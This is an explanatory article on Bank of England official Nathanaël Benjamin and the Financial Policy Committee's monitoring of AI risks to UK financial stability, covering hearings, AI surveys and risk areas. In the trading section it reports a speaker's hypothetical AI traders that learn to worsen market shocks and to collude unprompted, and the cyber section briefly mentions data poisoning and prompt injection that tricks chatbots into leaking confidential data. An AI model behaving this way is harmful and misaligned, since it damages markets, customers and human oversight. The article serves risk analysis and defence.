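# Nathanaël Benjamin and the Bank of England's monitoring of AI risks to financial stability

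## What has Nathanaël Benjamin said about AI and financial stability?

Nathanaël Benjamin has been the Bank of England's Executive Director for Financial Stability Strategy and Risk since December 2023. He joined its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which identifies and acts against risks to the UK financial system as a whole, at the same time. His known remarks on artificial intelligence since then consist of one answer in a written questionnaire, a few minutes of questions at each of two parliamentary hearings, and short passages in two 2025 speeches. The FPC has published far more on the subject, but as a committee, so its reports are not evidence of what any one member thinks.

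### The committee and its powers

The FPC came out of the reforms that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Reappoints Nathanaël Benjamin to FPC Through Dec. 3, 2029* (2026), its 13 members are six Bank staff, five outsiders, the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct and markets, and a non-voting Treasury representative. The committee's primary objective is financial stability, and it has a secondary duty to support the government's economic policy, which HM Treasury restated in *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026).

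Central bankers call this kind of work macroprudential because it concerns the whole financial system. Microprudential supervision deals with the safety and soundness of individual firms, and for banks and insurers it is the job of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank. A sound firm can still harm the system. Benjamin (2025), in *Picking what matters*, a speech to investment managers, gave the example of a firm that sells assets to protect its balance sheet. The sale may be sensible for that firm, and its supervisor has no reason to object, but it lowers the price and leaves everyone else who holds the same assets worse off. If they then sell for the same reason, the price falls again. A supervisor who looks at one firm at a time is not responsible for assessing the combined effect of these sales.

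The committee sets the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that banks build up in good times and that the committee can release in bad times so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The rate stood at 2% after the November 2026 meeting. The committee also limits the share of new mortgages that lenders may grant at high multiples of a borrower's income. Neither tool is specific to AI, and the committee's softer powers are more relevant. It can make recommendations to virtually any UK authority, as Benjamin said in the same speech, and it can warn publicly of a danger in the hope that firms will deal with it themselves.

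The FPC's recommendations may not be carried out, though. When Benjamin appeared before MPs in January 2025 with the Bank's Governor, Andrew Bailey, one of them asked what had happened to the FPC's proposal that the Pensions Regulator should take financial stability into account. Bailey replied that the previous government had agreed, but that only government could change the regulator's objectives and the change had not happened.

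### Benjamin's post

Benjamin trained as a mathematician, with a doctorate in applied probability from Oxford, and has spent his career in financial regulation. According to his official Bank of England biography, *Nathanaël Benjamin*, he joined the Financial Services Authority, the former UK regulator, in 2004 and was seconded to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York during the financial crisis. He later ran the division that built the Bank's capacity for public stress tests of the major banks, and then the team overseeing risk on the Bank's own balance sheet. His previous job, which he started in October 2021, covered authorisations, regulatory technology and the supervision of foreign banks and, like the earlier ones, was not an AI post.

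Benjamin's first term on the FPC ran from 4 December 2023 to 3 December 2026. On 4 December 2026 the Bank announced that Bailey, after consulting the Chancellor, had reappointed him until 3 December 2029, EconoTimes reported. According to the same report, his directorship also makes him responsible for ensuring that the FPC works effectively and for preparing the analysis on which it bases its judgements. That gives him a good deal of influence over what the committee looks at, but its conclusions are not his alone.

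Benjamin did not list AI among his priorities when he was appointed to the Financial Policy Committee (FPC). In the Bank of England's *Questionnaire for Nathanaël Benjamin on their appointment to the FPC*, which Parliament's Treasury Committee published on the day of his appointment hearing, he named private equity and private credit as the area where he was more worried than his colleagues and wanted the FPC to do more. He raised AI in answer to question 15, which invited him to mention any other risks.

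In his short answer there, he wrote that AI and machine learning were spreading through finance and could make firms more efficient, improve their risk management and bring new products. He said banks, insurers and microprudential regulators all had a part in controlling the risks. He was blunter than he has been elsewhere in doubting whether regulation was adequate, writing that "it is not clear that sectoral regulation is keeping pace", or that it had been calibrated to the complexity of the problem. Wider adoption could also "conceivably" threaten the whole system by amplifying herding (many firms taking similar positions or acting alike) and other behaviour that exaggerates booms and slumps, or by increasing cyber risk and the ties between firms. He said the FPC would consider the matter in 2024.

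### The hearing of January 2024

On 9 January 2024, Harriett Baldwin, who chaired the Treasury Committee, followed up on that answer by asking how the FPC would deal with growing risks from AI. In the Treasury Committee's *Appointment of Nathanaël Benjamin to the Financial Policy Committee* (2024), the exchange takes up eight questions, including a two-question digression on cyber attacks.

Benjamin began by saying that the public and private sectors were both "still in the foothills" of understanding how AI could help or harm finance. He then divided the risks between the two kinds of regulation. When computers take over decisions from people inside a firm, the quality and safety of that firm's decision-making may change, which would be a matter for the PRA.

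He named three dangers to the system as a whole. The first was herding, along with behaviour that follows the cycle and so reinforces it. This is the asset-sale problem again, but the firms' software might also lead them to sell at the same moment. The second was growing dependence on a few outside suppliers of AI software and technology. He used the regulators' term "critical third parties", which refers to suppliers whose failure could threaten UK financial stability and which the authorities can designate for direct oversight. The third was existing cyber risk, which he expected wide use of AI to worsen. He mentioned a 2022 discussion paper and a forum with industry as work already done, and conceded that much more was needed, "including by us", on financial stability specifically.

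At a parliamentary committee, Baldwin asked Benjamin whether he would be leading that work. Benjamin did not claim to be the Bank's head of AI risk, answering instead that the work would run across the Bank, with financial stability as one part of it.

Baldwin also asked about a "quantum apocalypse", meaning an attack on the financial system with massive computing power. After confirming that she was no longer asking about AI, Benjamin answered on cyber risk in general. He said that the Bank ran cyber stress tests and that cyber risk was one of the important current risks to financial stability.

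Another MP, Drew Hendry, asked how long the outstanding work would take and how hard it would be to put the necessary rules and tools in place. Benjamin said that regulators already had a toolkit for operational resilience, meaning firms' ability to keep services running through outages and attacks, and that banks were already doing a lot. Hendry pointed out that this did not answer the question, since Benjamin had just said more work was needed, and asked whether there was an assessment of that work. Benjamin replied that the work was in progress and that he expected "it will take several years for the use of AI to be decided". He added that AI's use was still much smaller than it might become.

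That sentence could mean that the Bank's work would take years, which is how Hendry understood it, or that the industry would need years to settle how it used the technology, giving regulators time to keep up. The next remark, on how limited AI's use still was, fits the second reading better. Hendry asked whether there was enough urgency. Benjamin said that there was "an increasing degree of focus" and that AI had risen in profile. When Hendry asked what "profile" meant, Benjamin said it meant relative priority. He did not say whether the Bank was giving AI enough priority.

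Benjamin's answer about the toolkit also covers less than it suggests. Rules on operational resilience apply to two of the three systemic dangers he had listed a few minutes earlier, the failure of a shared supplier and a cyber attack. They do little about herding, the danger he had put first, because it can happen even when every system is working as its owner intended. Benjamin named no tool for herding. His reassurance therefore does not quite contradict the questionnaire's doubt about regulation keeping pace, but it does not remove that doubt where herding is concerned.

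### A year later

Sharp swings in the share price of Nvidia, the chip maker, prompted Benjamin's fullest remarks on AI, on 29 January 2025. Baldwin, by then an ordinary member of the Treasury Committee, asked whether the FPC had changed its view of the risks from AI. In the Treasury Committee's *Bank of England Financial Stability Reports* (2025), Benjamin first distinguished the share prices of companies that invest in AI from what AI does inside the financial system. Those share prices depend on what investors think of the companies' prospects. The FPC was about to set out its thinking on AI inside the financial system, and did so in a report in April 2025.

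He then described two phases of adoption. In the first, financial firms use AI to automate what they already do. In the second, they use it to make judgements and take trading or management decisions. He said the sector was further along with one than with the other, but gave no figures. Most of the concern about systemic risk is about the second phase. Unlike software that sorts documents or drafts letters, software that decides what to buy and sell takes positions in markets, and if many firms' software makes similar decisions, their positions will be similar too.

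Benjamin still listed herding first, but now linked it to business decisions and to concentrated positions in markets. In 2024 he had spoken of concentration on AI providers, but now he was worried about "critical but less well-known third parties" that serve many firms at once through the same tools. An obscure supplier is in some ways a harder problem, because a firm may not realise that its competitors rely on it too.

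He also raised a risk he had not mentioned in 2024, that a single firm might adopt an AI-based strategy without understanding its eventual effect on the market and the economy. Even if firms aren't copying one another, one large firm's automated strategy could be enough to cause problems if its effects fall on others and the firm has no reason to consider them.

Benjamin did not mention cyber risk this time, but he was only giving examples, so the omission means little. Dame Colette Bowe, an external member of the FPC, brought it up shortly afterwards, saying she doubted whether crypto, AI or cyber had been on the committee's agenda when it started in 2013. Bailey, discussing that week's share prices rather than financial firms' use of AI, added that investors were demanding so little compensation for risk that a piece of news could move markets more than usual.

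Baldwin asked whether all this could amplify instability. "It could, absolutely," Benjamin said. He said the Bank was focused on monitoring the channels through which AI might affect stability and understanding what those channels were. "That is the stage we are at," he said. A year after Hendry's questions, Benjamin was still describing an effort to understand the problem, and he announced no new rule or date for one.

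### AI in the speeches

*Picking what matters*, Benjamin's speech of June 2025, is mostly about how the FPC should choose which risks to focus on, and it gives AI only a few lines. Benjamin described three modes in which the committee operates. It identifies risks by working out whether a change is a material threat to the services that households and businesses need. It acts if a risk is systemic. It monitors a risk that is not currently systemic or that someone is already mitigating. He listed AI under the first of these, alongside climate change and the growing concentration of critical suppliers.

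Benjamin has used "monitoring" in two senses. In January he used it to mean watching and trying to understand. In the June scheme, the committee monitors a risk once it has concluded that the risk needs no further action for now. Benjamin placed recent AI work under identification instead, implying that the committee was still establishing how serious the threat was.

In the speech, Benjamin also gave reasons why he might be slow to go further. He argued that trying to build resilience against every possible shock would choke growth and lead to what some have called the "stability of the graveyard". He said that before acting, the committee should consider whether an issue is systemic under plausible scenarios, whether other authorities are largely dealing with it, and whether anything has materially changed. He did not publicly apply these tests to AI. If he had, the second would probably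 have favoured leaving much of the work to the PRA and FCA, and the third would have meant revisiting the question often because the technology is changing so fast.

Elsewhere in the speech, Benjamin called AI adoption, along with other changes, "potentially transformative" and a source of both new opportunities and new operational risks. He also listed AI among the investments that could make small firms more productive. He gave the benefits more weight in December 2025, in a Newcastle speech about how finance could support economic growth. The FPC had just published recommendations in three priority areas at the Chancellor's request, and Benjamin presented them as the committee's. One area was the responsible adoption of new technology, including AI, by financial firms. The first obstacle he described was the high cost of cyber-resilience, especially for technology-heavy firms.

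His other recent speeches have covered different subjects. In July 2025 he spoke about how cash reaches the parts of the financial system that need it. In *It's all about the role of money*, Benjamin (2026) explained in general terms why the Bank does what it does and applied this to bank capital, private credit and hedge funds, without mentioning AI.

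## How does the Bank find out how financial firms use AI?

The Bank gets figures on AI adoption mainly from the AI Survey, a questionnaire that it and the FCA ran in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Benjamin gave MPs no figures for his two phases of adoption. Since 2020 the Bank and the FCA have also set up two discussion groups on AI and published a discussion paper for comment, and the PRA has held roundtables with banks and insurers.

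### Who answers the survey

The survey goes to firms that the Bank or the FCA regulates, so the technology companies that supply them do not take part. The first survey, in 2019, went to almost 300 firms, and the FCA reported 106 replies.

In 2022 the regulators sent the questionnaire to 168 firms and 71 replied, according to the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022). The Bank approached 73 of the firms, mostly banks and insurers, and 70% replied. The response rate was 21% (20 firms) among the 95 that the FCA approached, which included fund managers, brokers, exchanges and firms that trade with their own money. The sample leaned towards large firms, and no small fintech company or start-up replied. The regulators acknowledged that firms already using machine learning might be more likely to respond, and warned against treating the results as representative of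 the whole industry.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) drew on 118 replies but did not give the number of firms approached. Fifty replies came from UK banks, 19 from insurers and 18 from international banks, which answered for their UK operations. The remaining 31 came from non-bank lenders, investment and capital markets firms, and a mixed group of payment firms, exchanges and other market infrastructure. The mixed group had the lowest rate of AI use, at 57%, but it had at most 18 firms, so one more firm using AI would have raised the figure by over five percentage points. The small number of replies from investment firms matters more for financial stability, because herding happens through trading in markets and these firms do much of that trading.

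The Bank of England published its fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The survey was voluntary and ran online until 31 July, and Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, encouraged all firms to take part. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports 196 respondents, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. The larger sample is an improvement, but firms that volunteer may still be unusually interested in AI.

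Estimates of AI use depend partly on which firms are surveyed. In early 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. A few months earlier, the Bank and FCA had found that 75% of their respondents used it. The government's survey covered a wider range of businesses, and across the economy larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have adopted AI. The Bank's 75% is not the share of all British financial firms that use AI, though the Bank has good reason to care most about large firms, because their failures and forced sales do the most damage.

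### How far adoption has gone

The last three surveys produced these headline figures. "Third-party" uses are those for which an outside company did most of the development or deployment.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that answered | 71 | 118 | 196 (105 in full) |
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all uses | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Uses that firms rated highly material | no equivalent | 16% | about 7% |
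| Third-party share of highly material uses | no equivalent | 35% | 53% |

The 2022 report's headline figure was that 72% of firms were "using or developing" machine learning. The 2024 report gives that result as 58% using AI and 14% planning to, so the 72% should be compared with the 85% of firms that were using or planning to use AI in 2024. Comparing it with the 75% that were already using AI would wrongly suggest that almost nothing had changed.

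Even then, the surveys are only loosely comparable. In 2022 the regulators asked about machine learning, which they described as programs that build a model from data and use it to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. In 2024 they asked about AI, which they defined as the simulation of human intelligence by machines. A firm could answer no to the first question and yes to the second without having adopted any new technology. The regulators cautioned in 2026 that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparison with the earlier surveys. The rise from 58% to 86% is large enough that adoption has almost certainly grown, but it is not a reliable measure of how fast.

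The figures on how many AI applications each firm uses are harder to interpret. In 2022 respondents expected the median number to increase by over 3.5 times in three years. In 2024 they expected it to rise from 9 to 21 in three years. Large UK banks already had a median of 39 and large international banks 49. The published results do not follow the same firms from one survey to the next, so they cannot test these forecasts directly, but a rough check is possible. In 2024, 56% of the firms using AI had ten uses or fewer, and respondents expected that share to fall to 31% by 2027. In 2026 almost half of firms still reported ten or fewer, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The typical firm may be expanding its use of AI more slowly than it planned, although the 2026 sample may also have included more small firms.

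The ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of all the systems reported in 2026, so any figure given as a share of systems depends heavily on how those ten firms count theirs.

### What firms use AI for, and how much it matters

The kind of AI that financial firms use changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of uses. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made up 17% of uses, and were most prominent in legal departments (29% of uses there) and human resources (28%). By 2026 generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code or images, made up 56% of reported systems, according to DIGIT. Foundation models and generative AI are overlapping but not identical categories, though the difference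 in labels is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Firms use much of this AI for back-office work. Operations and IT accounted for about 22% of uses in 2024 and 31% in 2026, when no other area exceeded 11%.

Firms also rate how material each use is, considering things like the number of customers affected, its importance to business decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency. The share of uses rated highly material fell from 16% in 2024 to around 7% in 2026, although the number of them rose, as Wraight noted. The total number of reported uses must therefore have more than doubled, partly because more firms answered, with most of the increase coming from less material uses.

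The 2022 survey has no figure comparable with the later percentages. Firms reported how far they had deployed each application and described 14% of applications as critical to a business area, but an application can be critical to one department without affecting the firm's solvency.

Materiality ratings can also miss macroprudential risk, because each firm makes a microprudential judgement about how much a system matters to that firm. If a hundred firms use the same minor tool from the same supplier, each can correctly rate it as low in materiality. Adding up their ratings won't reveal that the tool's failure would disrupt all of them at once.

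### Suppliers

The survey approaches that problem by asking firms about their suppliers. In 2024 it asked each firm to list its top three providers of cloud computing, models and data. The three cloud providers named most often accounted for 73% of all cloud providers named. The equivalent figure was 44% for models, up from 18% in 2022, and 33% for data, up from 25%. In 2026 the three largest providers had 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships.

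The most striking of these changes is the rise in concentration among model providers, which fits with the spread of foundation models, since few companies can afford to build them. However, these percentages measure how often firms name a supplier, not how much work it does for them or how quickly they could replace it. Asking firms for their top three suppliers is also better for detecting big suppliers than the obscure ones that worried Benjamin, which might serve many firms without making any firm's list.

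The third-party share probably understates how much firms depend on outside companies, because a system can count as internal even if it relies on them. In 2022 the regulators pointed out that the line between internal and external systems was becoming less clear, because a firm may write its own model but run it on another company's cloud or feed it another company's data.

Firms understand third-party AI less well than the AI they develop themselves. In 2024, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used and 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators attributed the gap in understanding largely to third-party models. The 2026 survey separated the two kinds of system. Wraight reported that 77% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the systems they had developed themselves, while 24% said the same of third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts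 and the vendor's assurances.

This also limits the survey, since a firm can't report accurately on a system it doesn't understand. In 2022 some firms were unsure what kind of model they were using because a supplier had built it. In 2024 respondents named embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most. A firm that doesn't know its accounting software contains a model will leave that model out of its answers.

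### How much AI decides on its own

According to the 2024 report, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Some were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions itself but left critical or ambiguous ones to a person. These made up 24%, but the report is unclear on whether that is a share of all uses or only of the automated ones. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous.

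These figures suggest that Benjamin's second phase, in which AI makes decisions, had begun by 2024 but that people were still closely involved. The figures don't show what was being decided, since a program that flags a suspicious payment and one that sells a bond would both count as automated decision-making.

The 2026 survey dealt with agentic AI, that is, systems that use tools and take actions on their own to reach a set goal. Among the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. DIGIT gave a breakdown by what the agents may do:

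- 80% of firms used them to support human decisions.
- 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

The last figure, from 2026, is a share of firms, whereas the 2% reported in 2024 was a share of uses. Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. The published percentage does not show which firms they are or what their agents do, so readers cannot tell from it whether the number is negligible.

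Few firms use AI agents for the activities that would worry the FPC most. Even with plans for the coming year included, no more than 9% expected to use them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, drew the same conclusion about trading. This is the best available evidence that AI agents are not yet a large force in UK markets. It is weaker evidence about herding, because trading models that are not agents can also produce the same signals as competitors' models, and people who follow those signals will still sell at the same time. To detect herding, regulators would need to know what positions firms hold and how their models respond to the same news, which a survey that counts systems cannot show.

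### What firms fear

The surveys also ask firms for their opinions, which have become more pessimistic. In 2022 respondents rated the risks of machine learning as low to medium and expected them to stay there. In 2024 they rated the average risk slightly above medium. They ranked cybersecurity as the greatest risk to the financial system, followed by dependence on critical third parties and then the use of common data or models, which is the closest of the three to herding.

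Cyber risk still ranked first in 2026. 57% of respondents rated the current risk of criminals or others exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be high or severe in one to three years. For critical third-party dependencies, 40% gave those ratings to the current risk and 63% expected them in one to three years. A firm's view of systemic risk deserves less weight than its view of its own suppliers, because no firm sees the whole system and firms read the same news and regulators' speeches.

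Firms' controls on AI have not kept up with their policies. In 2026, 94% of full-survey respondents had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, periodic reviews of their systems or tests for data leakage. Firms have a motive to look good to a regulator, so their admission of gaps in controls is more believable than the 94% figure.

### What the Bank learns from discussion

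One of the main findings of the first survey, in 2019, was that the public and private sectors needed to talk more. In response, the Bank and FCA set up their first discussion group, the AI Public-Private Forum, in 2020 to explore what was holding back adoption and how to reduce the risks. The Forum traced those risks to data, models and governance, and the 2022 survey organised its questions about risk in the same way. In its final report, published by the time of that survey, the Forum warned that a shortage of skills could make it harder to monitor models as well as to build them, and said that machine learning might need its own governance principles.

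Participants in a discussion may point out questions the regulators have missed, whereas a survey covers only the questions someone has already thought of.

In October 2022 the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published a discussion paper, DP5/22, on how existing rules apply to AI, whether firms needed them clarified and how policy could support safe adoption. In the survey published that month, almost half of respondents said that PRA or FCA rules constrained their use of machine learning, though only 5% called the constraint large. A quarter of respondents attributed the constraint to a lack of clarity in the rules. The regulators summarised the replies to DP5/22 in a feedback statement, FS2/23, on 26 October 2023 (Snagg and Wildner, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Services Sector*). Benjamin cited both the Forum and the discussion paper at his appointment hearing.

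The current group is the AI Consortium, which first met in May 2025. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium* page, it aims to identify how firms use or could use AI, including new capabilities, and to discuss the benefits and risks. Its co-chairs are Sarah Breeden, the Bank's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, and David Geale, who is responsible for payments and digital finance at the FCA. Benjamin is not a co-chair. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium List of participants* includes the head of responsible AI at Lloyds Banking Group, the head of model risk management at Commerzbank, the chief risk officer of the small-business lender Allica Bank, an academic from the University of Surrey and an investment strategist from the AI company Axyon.

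People who build, buy and check these systems can tell the Bank about a development before it is widespread enough among firms to show up in a survey. The Consortium also meets more often than the Bank runs the survey. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) cover meetings in May and October 2025, and the Consortium met again in February and June 2026. The Bank publishes the minutes about two months after each meeting. According to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the Bank's plans for 2026 included a report from the Consortium.

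The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) carry a notice that they do not reflect the views of the members' own institutions, the Bank or the FCA, and should not be taken as a sign of future policy. Some members also have interests to defend. For example, techUK, a trade body that represents technology companies, has a director in the Consortium. In November 2026 it published a report arguing that UK finance does not need to own its technology to be in control of it, which may well be right.

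The PRA held separate roundtables in late 2025 with newer banks, insurers and the largest international banks. Participants broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Because these firms would have to comply with any such rules, their view is poor evidence of whether financial stability requires them.

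The roundtables were more informative about what slows adoption. In the 2024 survey, the most common constraint outside regulation was the broad category of "safety, security and robustness of AI models". RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports more specifically that cautious risk departments and traditional methods of validating models were holding up projects. The firms saw this as an obstacle, but from the Bank's point of view, a risk department that delays a model it can't validate may be doing its job.

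The Bank planned to repeat the roundtables in 2026 and to extend its wider conversations about AI beyond the firms it regulates. Those conversations could then include some of the suppliers that the survey does not reach.

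## Which AI risks does the Financial Policy Committee watch, and by what signs?

The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches four areas of AI risk: the use of AI in banks' and insurers' main financial decisions, its use in trading and investment, firms' reliance on outside suppliers of AI, and cyber attacks. It set these out in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* on 9 April 2025.

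Benjamin named the last three as systemic risks when he appeared before the Treasury Committee in January 2024. He also mentioned decisions that machines make inside a firm, but as a microprudential matter for the PRA. Fifteen months later, the FPC treated those decisions as a possible risk to the whole system too. This is compatible with Benjamin's position, because the FPC still relied on the supervision of individual firms as a first defence. It was also concerned that many firms could share the same flaw.

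The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings on 4 and 8 April* (2025) gives only two examples of how AI could threaten financial stability: traders taking similar positions and firms relying on a few suppliers. The committee agreed that the implications of AI could change quickly and unexpectedly, so its monitoring had to be flexible and forward-looking.

The FPC also mentioned an indirect risk outside the four areas. If AI ruins an industry's business model, companies in that industry may fail to repay their loans. The committee thought this could be significant in the long run but found it too uncertain to assess.

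### Lending and insurance decisions

When the FPC published its report, banks as a whole had barely begun to use AI to manage credit risk. Some already used established techniques such as gradient boosting to screen and score applicants, price loans and decide how much to set aside for losses. Insurers widely used AI models to set prices and decide which risks to accept.

The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) described how a shared flaw in AI models could harm the whole financial system. Many firms might build their models with the same open-source component or data library, which contains an error nobody has noticed. They would all misjudge the same risk and lend too much, too cheaply, to the wrong borrowers. When the loans went bad, several important banks would lose money at once. Those banks might then cut new lending, or people might lose confidence in other banks too, making it harder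 for households and businesses unconnected with the original mistake to borrow. The FPC compared this to the 2008 crisis, when a collective mispricing of risk helped to fuel a debt bubble.

An example with invented numbers shows why the supervisor of a single lender could miss the problem. Ten lenders have £100 billion of loans each, and each one's estimate of its future losses has a typical error (one standard deviation) of one percentage point, or £1 billion. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out, and the typical error in the total is about £3.2 billion (£1 billion times the square root of ten). If all ten lenders use one model that is wrong in the same way everywhere, the errors add up, and the typical error in the total is £10 billion. In both cases, each lender's supervisor sees a typical error of £1 billion.

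Lenders don't have to use identical models for this to matter. If the correlation between any two lenders' errors is 0.5, the system's typical error is about £7.4 billion.

A shared model might be better than the ones it replaces. In this example, though, it would have to cut each lender's typical error to about a third of a percentage point for the system to be as safe as it was with ten independent models. A lender choosing a model for itself would accept a much smaller improvement, because it has no reason to consider the loss of diversity.

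The committee also said that a biased or badly calibrated model could harm customers by denying them loans or insurance. Firms that used such a model could face legal challenges and have to pay compensation, and it might be unclear who was liable for the model's decisions.

AI may also make banks safer by measuring risk more accurately than the methods it replaces. Lenders that can use more kinds of data may be able to lend to sound small companies they would otherwise turn away. Regulators already have rules on model risk, data and governance, and a regime that holds senior managers personally accountable.

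### Trading and investment

The FPC's main concern about markets was herding. Trading firms might use the same few models or data sets, or separately arrive at very similar designs, and so take similar positions. If they had bought assets with borrowed money, a fall in prices could force them to sell together, which would push prices down further. In a core market such as government bonds, this could make it harder or more expensive for businesses and households to borrow.

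The committee drew on an argument by Jonathan Hall, one of its external members. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech that gave his personal views, Hall imagined two trading programs built on deep neural networks, which are models with many layers of adjustable connections. The behaviour of these models is hard to explain or predict, even for their developers.

Hall called the first program "Val". It estimates what an asset is really worth and trades when the market price differs. If Val did better than human traders, investors would move their money to programs like it and the humans would leave the market. Prices would reflect news more quickly, but there would be a narrower range of opinions in the market. As more money followed the same strategy, funds would also have to borrow more to keep up their returns, so a surprise would do more damage. Hall had seen something like this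 early in his trading career, when the hedge fund LTCM almost collapsed after the Russian crisis of 1998.

Val might also be brittle. Hall described an experiment in which researchers changed a panda photograph too slightly for people to notice, and a neural network then confidently identified the animal as a gibbon. A tiny change in prices might likewise switch a trading program from buying to heavy selling. A human overseer would struggle to tell whether the program had made a mistake or spotted something important.

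The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that the programs would be alike. Hall conceded that programs trained on different data, or to make money over different periods, might be as varied as human traders, and he called his expectation that they would be similar an intuition. The FPC's report gives some support to the view that they would vary. Trading firms and hedge funds told the Bank that they tended to develop their models in-house, and that in experiments they had generally found no single technique that was best at everything. Hall reasoned that such variety would not last, because once firms agree on the best design, they have little financial reason to invest in a different one.

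The second program, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do. Hall worried that a program trained only to maximise profit could learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, and then learn to make shocks worse. This might go unnoticed on a normal day. Programs like Flo might also learn to collude. Hall cited a simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) in which AI traders in some settings made almost as much profit as a full cartel, although nobody had designed them to collude. Prices in the simulated market became less informative, and trading became harder.

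The FPC included both dangers in its report. Unlike herding, neither requires many firms to hold similar positions, so data on crowded trades might not reveal them.

Hall stressed that he was describing a possible future and had seen nothing like it in the market. The FPC likewise found that autonomous trading models did not seem to be widely used in 2025. It explained that such models need a lot of good data, which many markets lack, and can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those they were trained on. The firms using neural networks mostly ran them within fixed rules and with a person involved.

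Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their view fits the 2026 AI Survey, in which few firms planned to let agents execute trades. Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden nevertheless warned in June 2026 that agents could amplify volatility if they all responded in the same way to similar prompts (*Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, The Business Times, 2026). Hall again raised collusion and volatility that November (*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski, 2026).

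Hall proposed testing trading programs in simulated markets alongside other programs, training them on the regulators' rule book and giving human managers a kill switch. He also wanted stress tests to look for hidden tendencies to amplify shocks. The Bank has since begun one such study. In Project Logos, it and the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub use simulated markets to study AI agents acting as portfolio managers, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Such a simulation can show whether herding or collusion is possible, but the result depends on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones firms use.

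AI could also make markets more stable. The FPC noted that better risk management might leave fewer indebted firms exposed to a sudden price move, which would reduce forced sales. Investment managers might also use AI to offer clients more customised portfolios, which would make holdings less alike.

### Suppliers and cyber attacks

AI could harm the public even if no firm makes a bad financial decision. Many firms might rely on the same supplier's AI model to serve customers. If the model failed and they could not quickly switch to another, they might all be unable to provide vital services such as time-critical payments. The FPC pointed to the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike temporarily disrupted some banking and payment services.

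Firms that build their own models are also exposed to suppliers, through the cloud services and data they buy. The committee expected very powerful models to come mostly from outside suppliers, and noted that specialised suppliers might be hard to identify.

The wide availability of open-source models could reduce concentration, because a firm that runs a model itself depends less on the company that made it, and its service may be more reliable as a result. But the danger in the lending example would remain, because ten banks could each run their own copy of the same model and all make the same error in their lending decisions.

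Existing protections included operational resilience rules for firms and a new regime for critical third parties, which could be extended to AI suppliers. The Bank, other authorities and industry were also working on guidance about which risks suppliers should manage and which their customers should.

The FPC said that criminals and hostile states could use AI to carry out more cyber attacks and make them more sophisticated. Firms' own AI could also give attackers new ways in. Attackers might corrupt the data used to train a model, or write instructions that trick a customer-service chatbot into revealing confidential information. If several important firms used models with the same weakness, one method of attack could work against all of them. The disruption could spread to firms that depended on the victims, or frighten customers of other firms.

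Firms can also use AI to detect malicious software and money laundering. The committee foresaw a possible arms race between firms and attackers and declined to predict who would benefit more. By November 2026 it was more worried, and said in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that developments in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

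### What the committee looks at

The FPC's April 2025 report matched each area with examples of the information the committee already had:

| Area | Current sources |
|---|---|
| Lending and insurance decisions | AI Survey answers on decisions that AI informs or drives; supervisors' knowledge of firms; information from other authorities in the UK and abroad |
| Trading and investment | AI Survey answers on trading decisions; conversations with market participants; supervisors' knowledge of firms; market data such as volatility and trends in positions; outside research and commentary |
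| Suppliers | AI Survey answers on third-party systems; market shares of common AI suppliers; supervisors' knowledge of firms |
| Cyber attacks | An industry and government taskforce on AI; supervisors' knowledge of firms; the G7's group of cyber experts |

The taskforce in the last row belongs to the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which firms and authorities work together to keep services running. It was writing scenarios of how attackers could use generative AI, including to get around security checks on a large scale. Cyber risk is the only area for which the table lists neither the AI Survey nor any market data, although the survey asks firms how serious they think the risk is.

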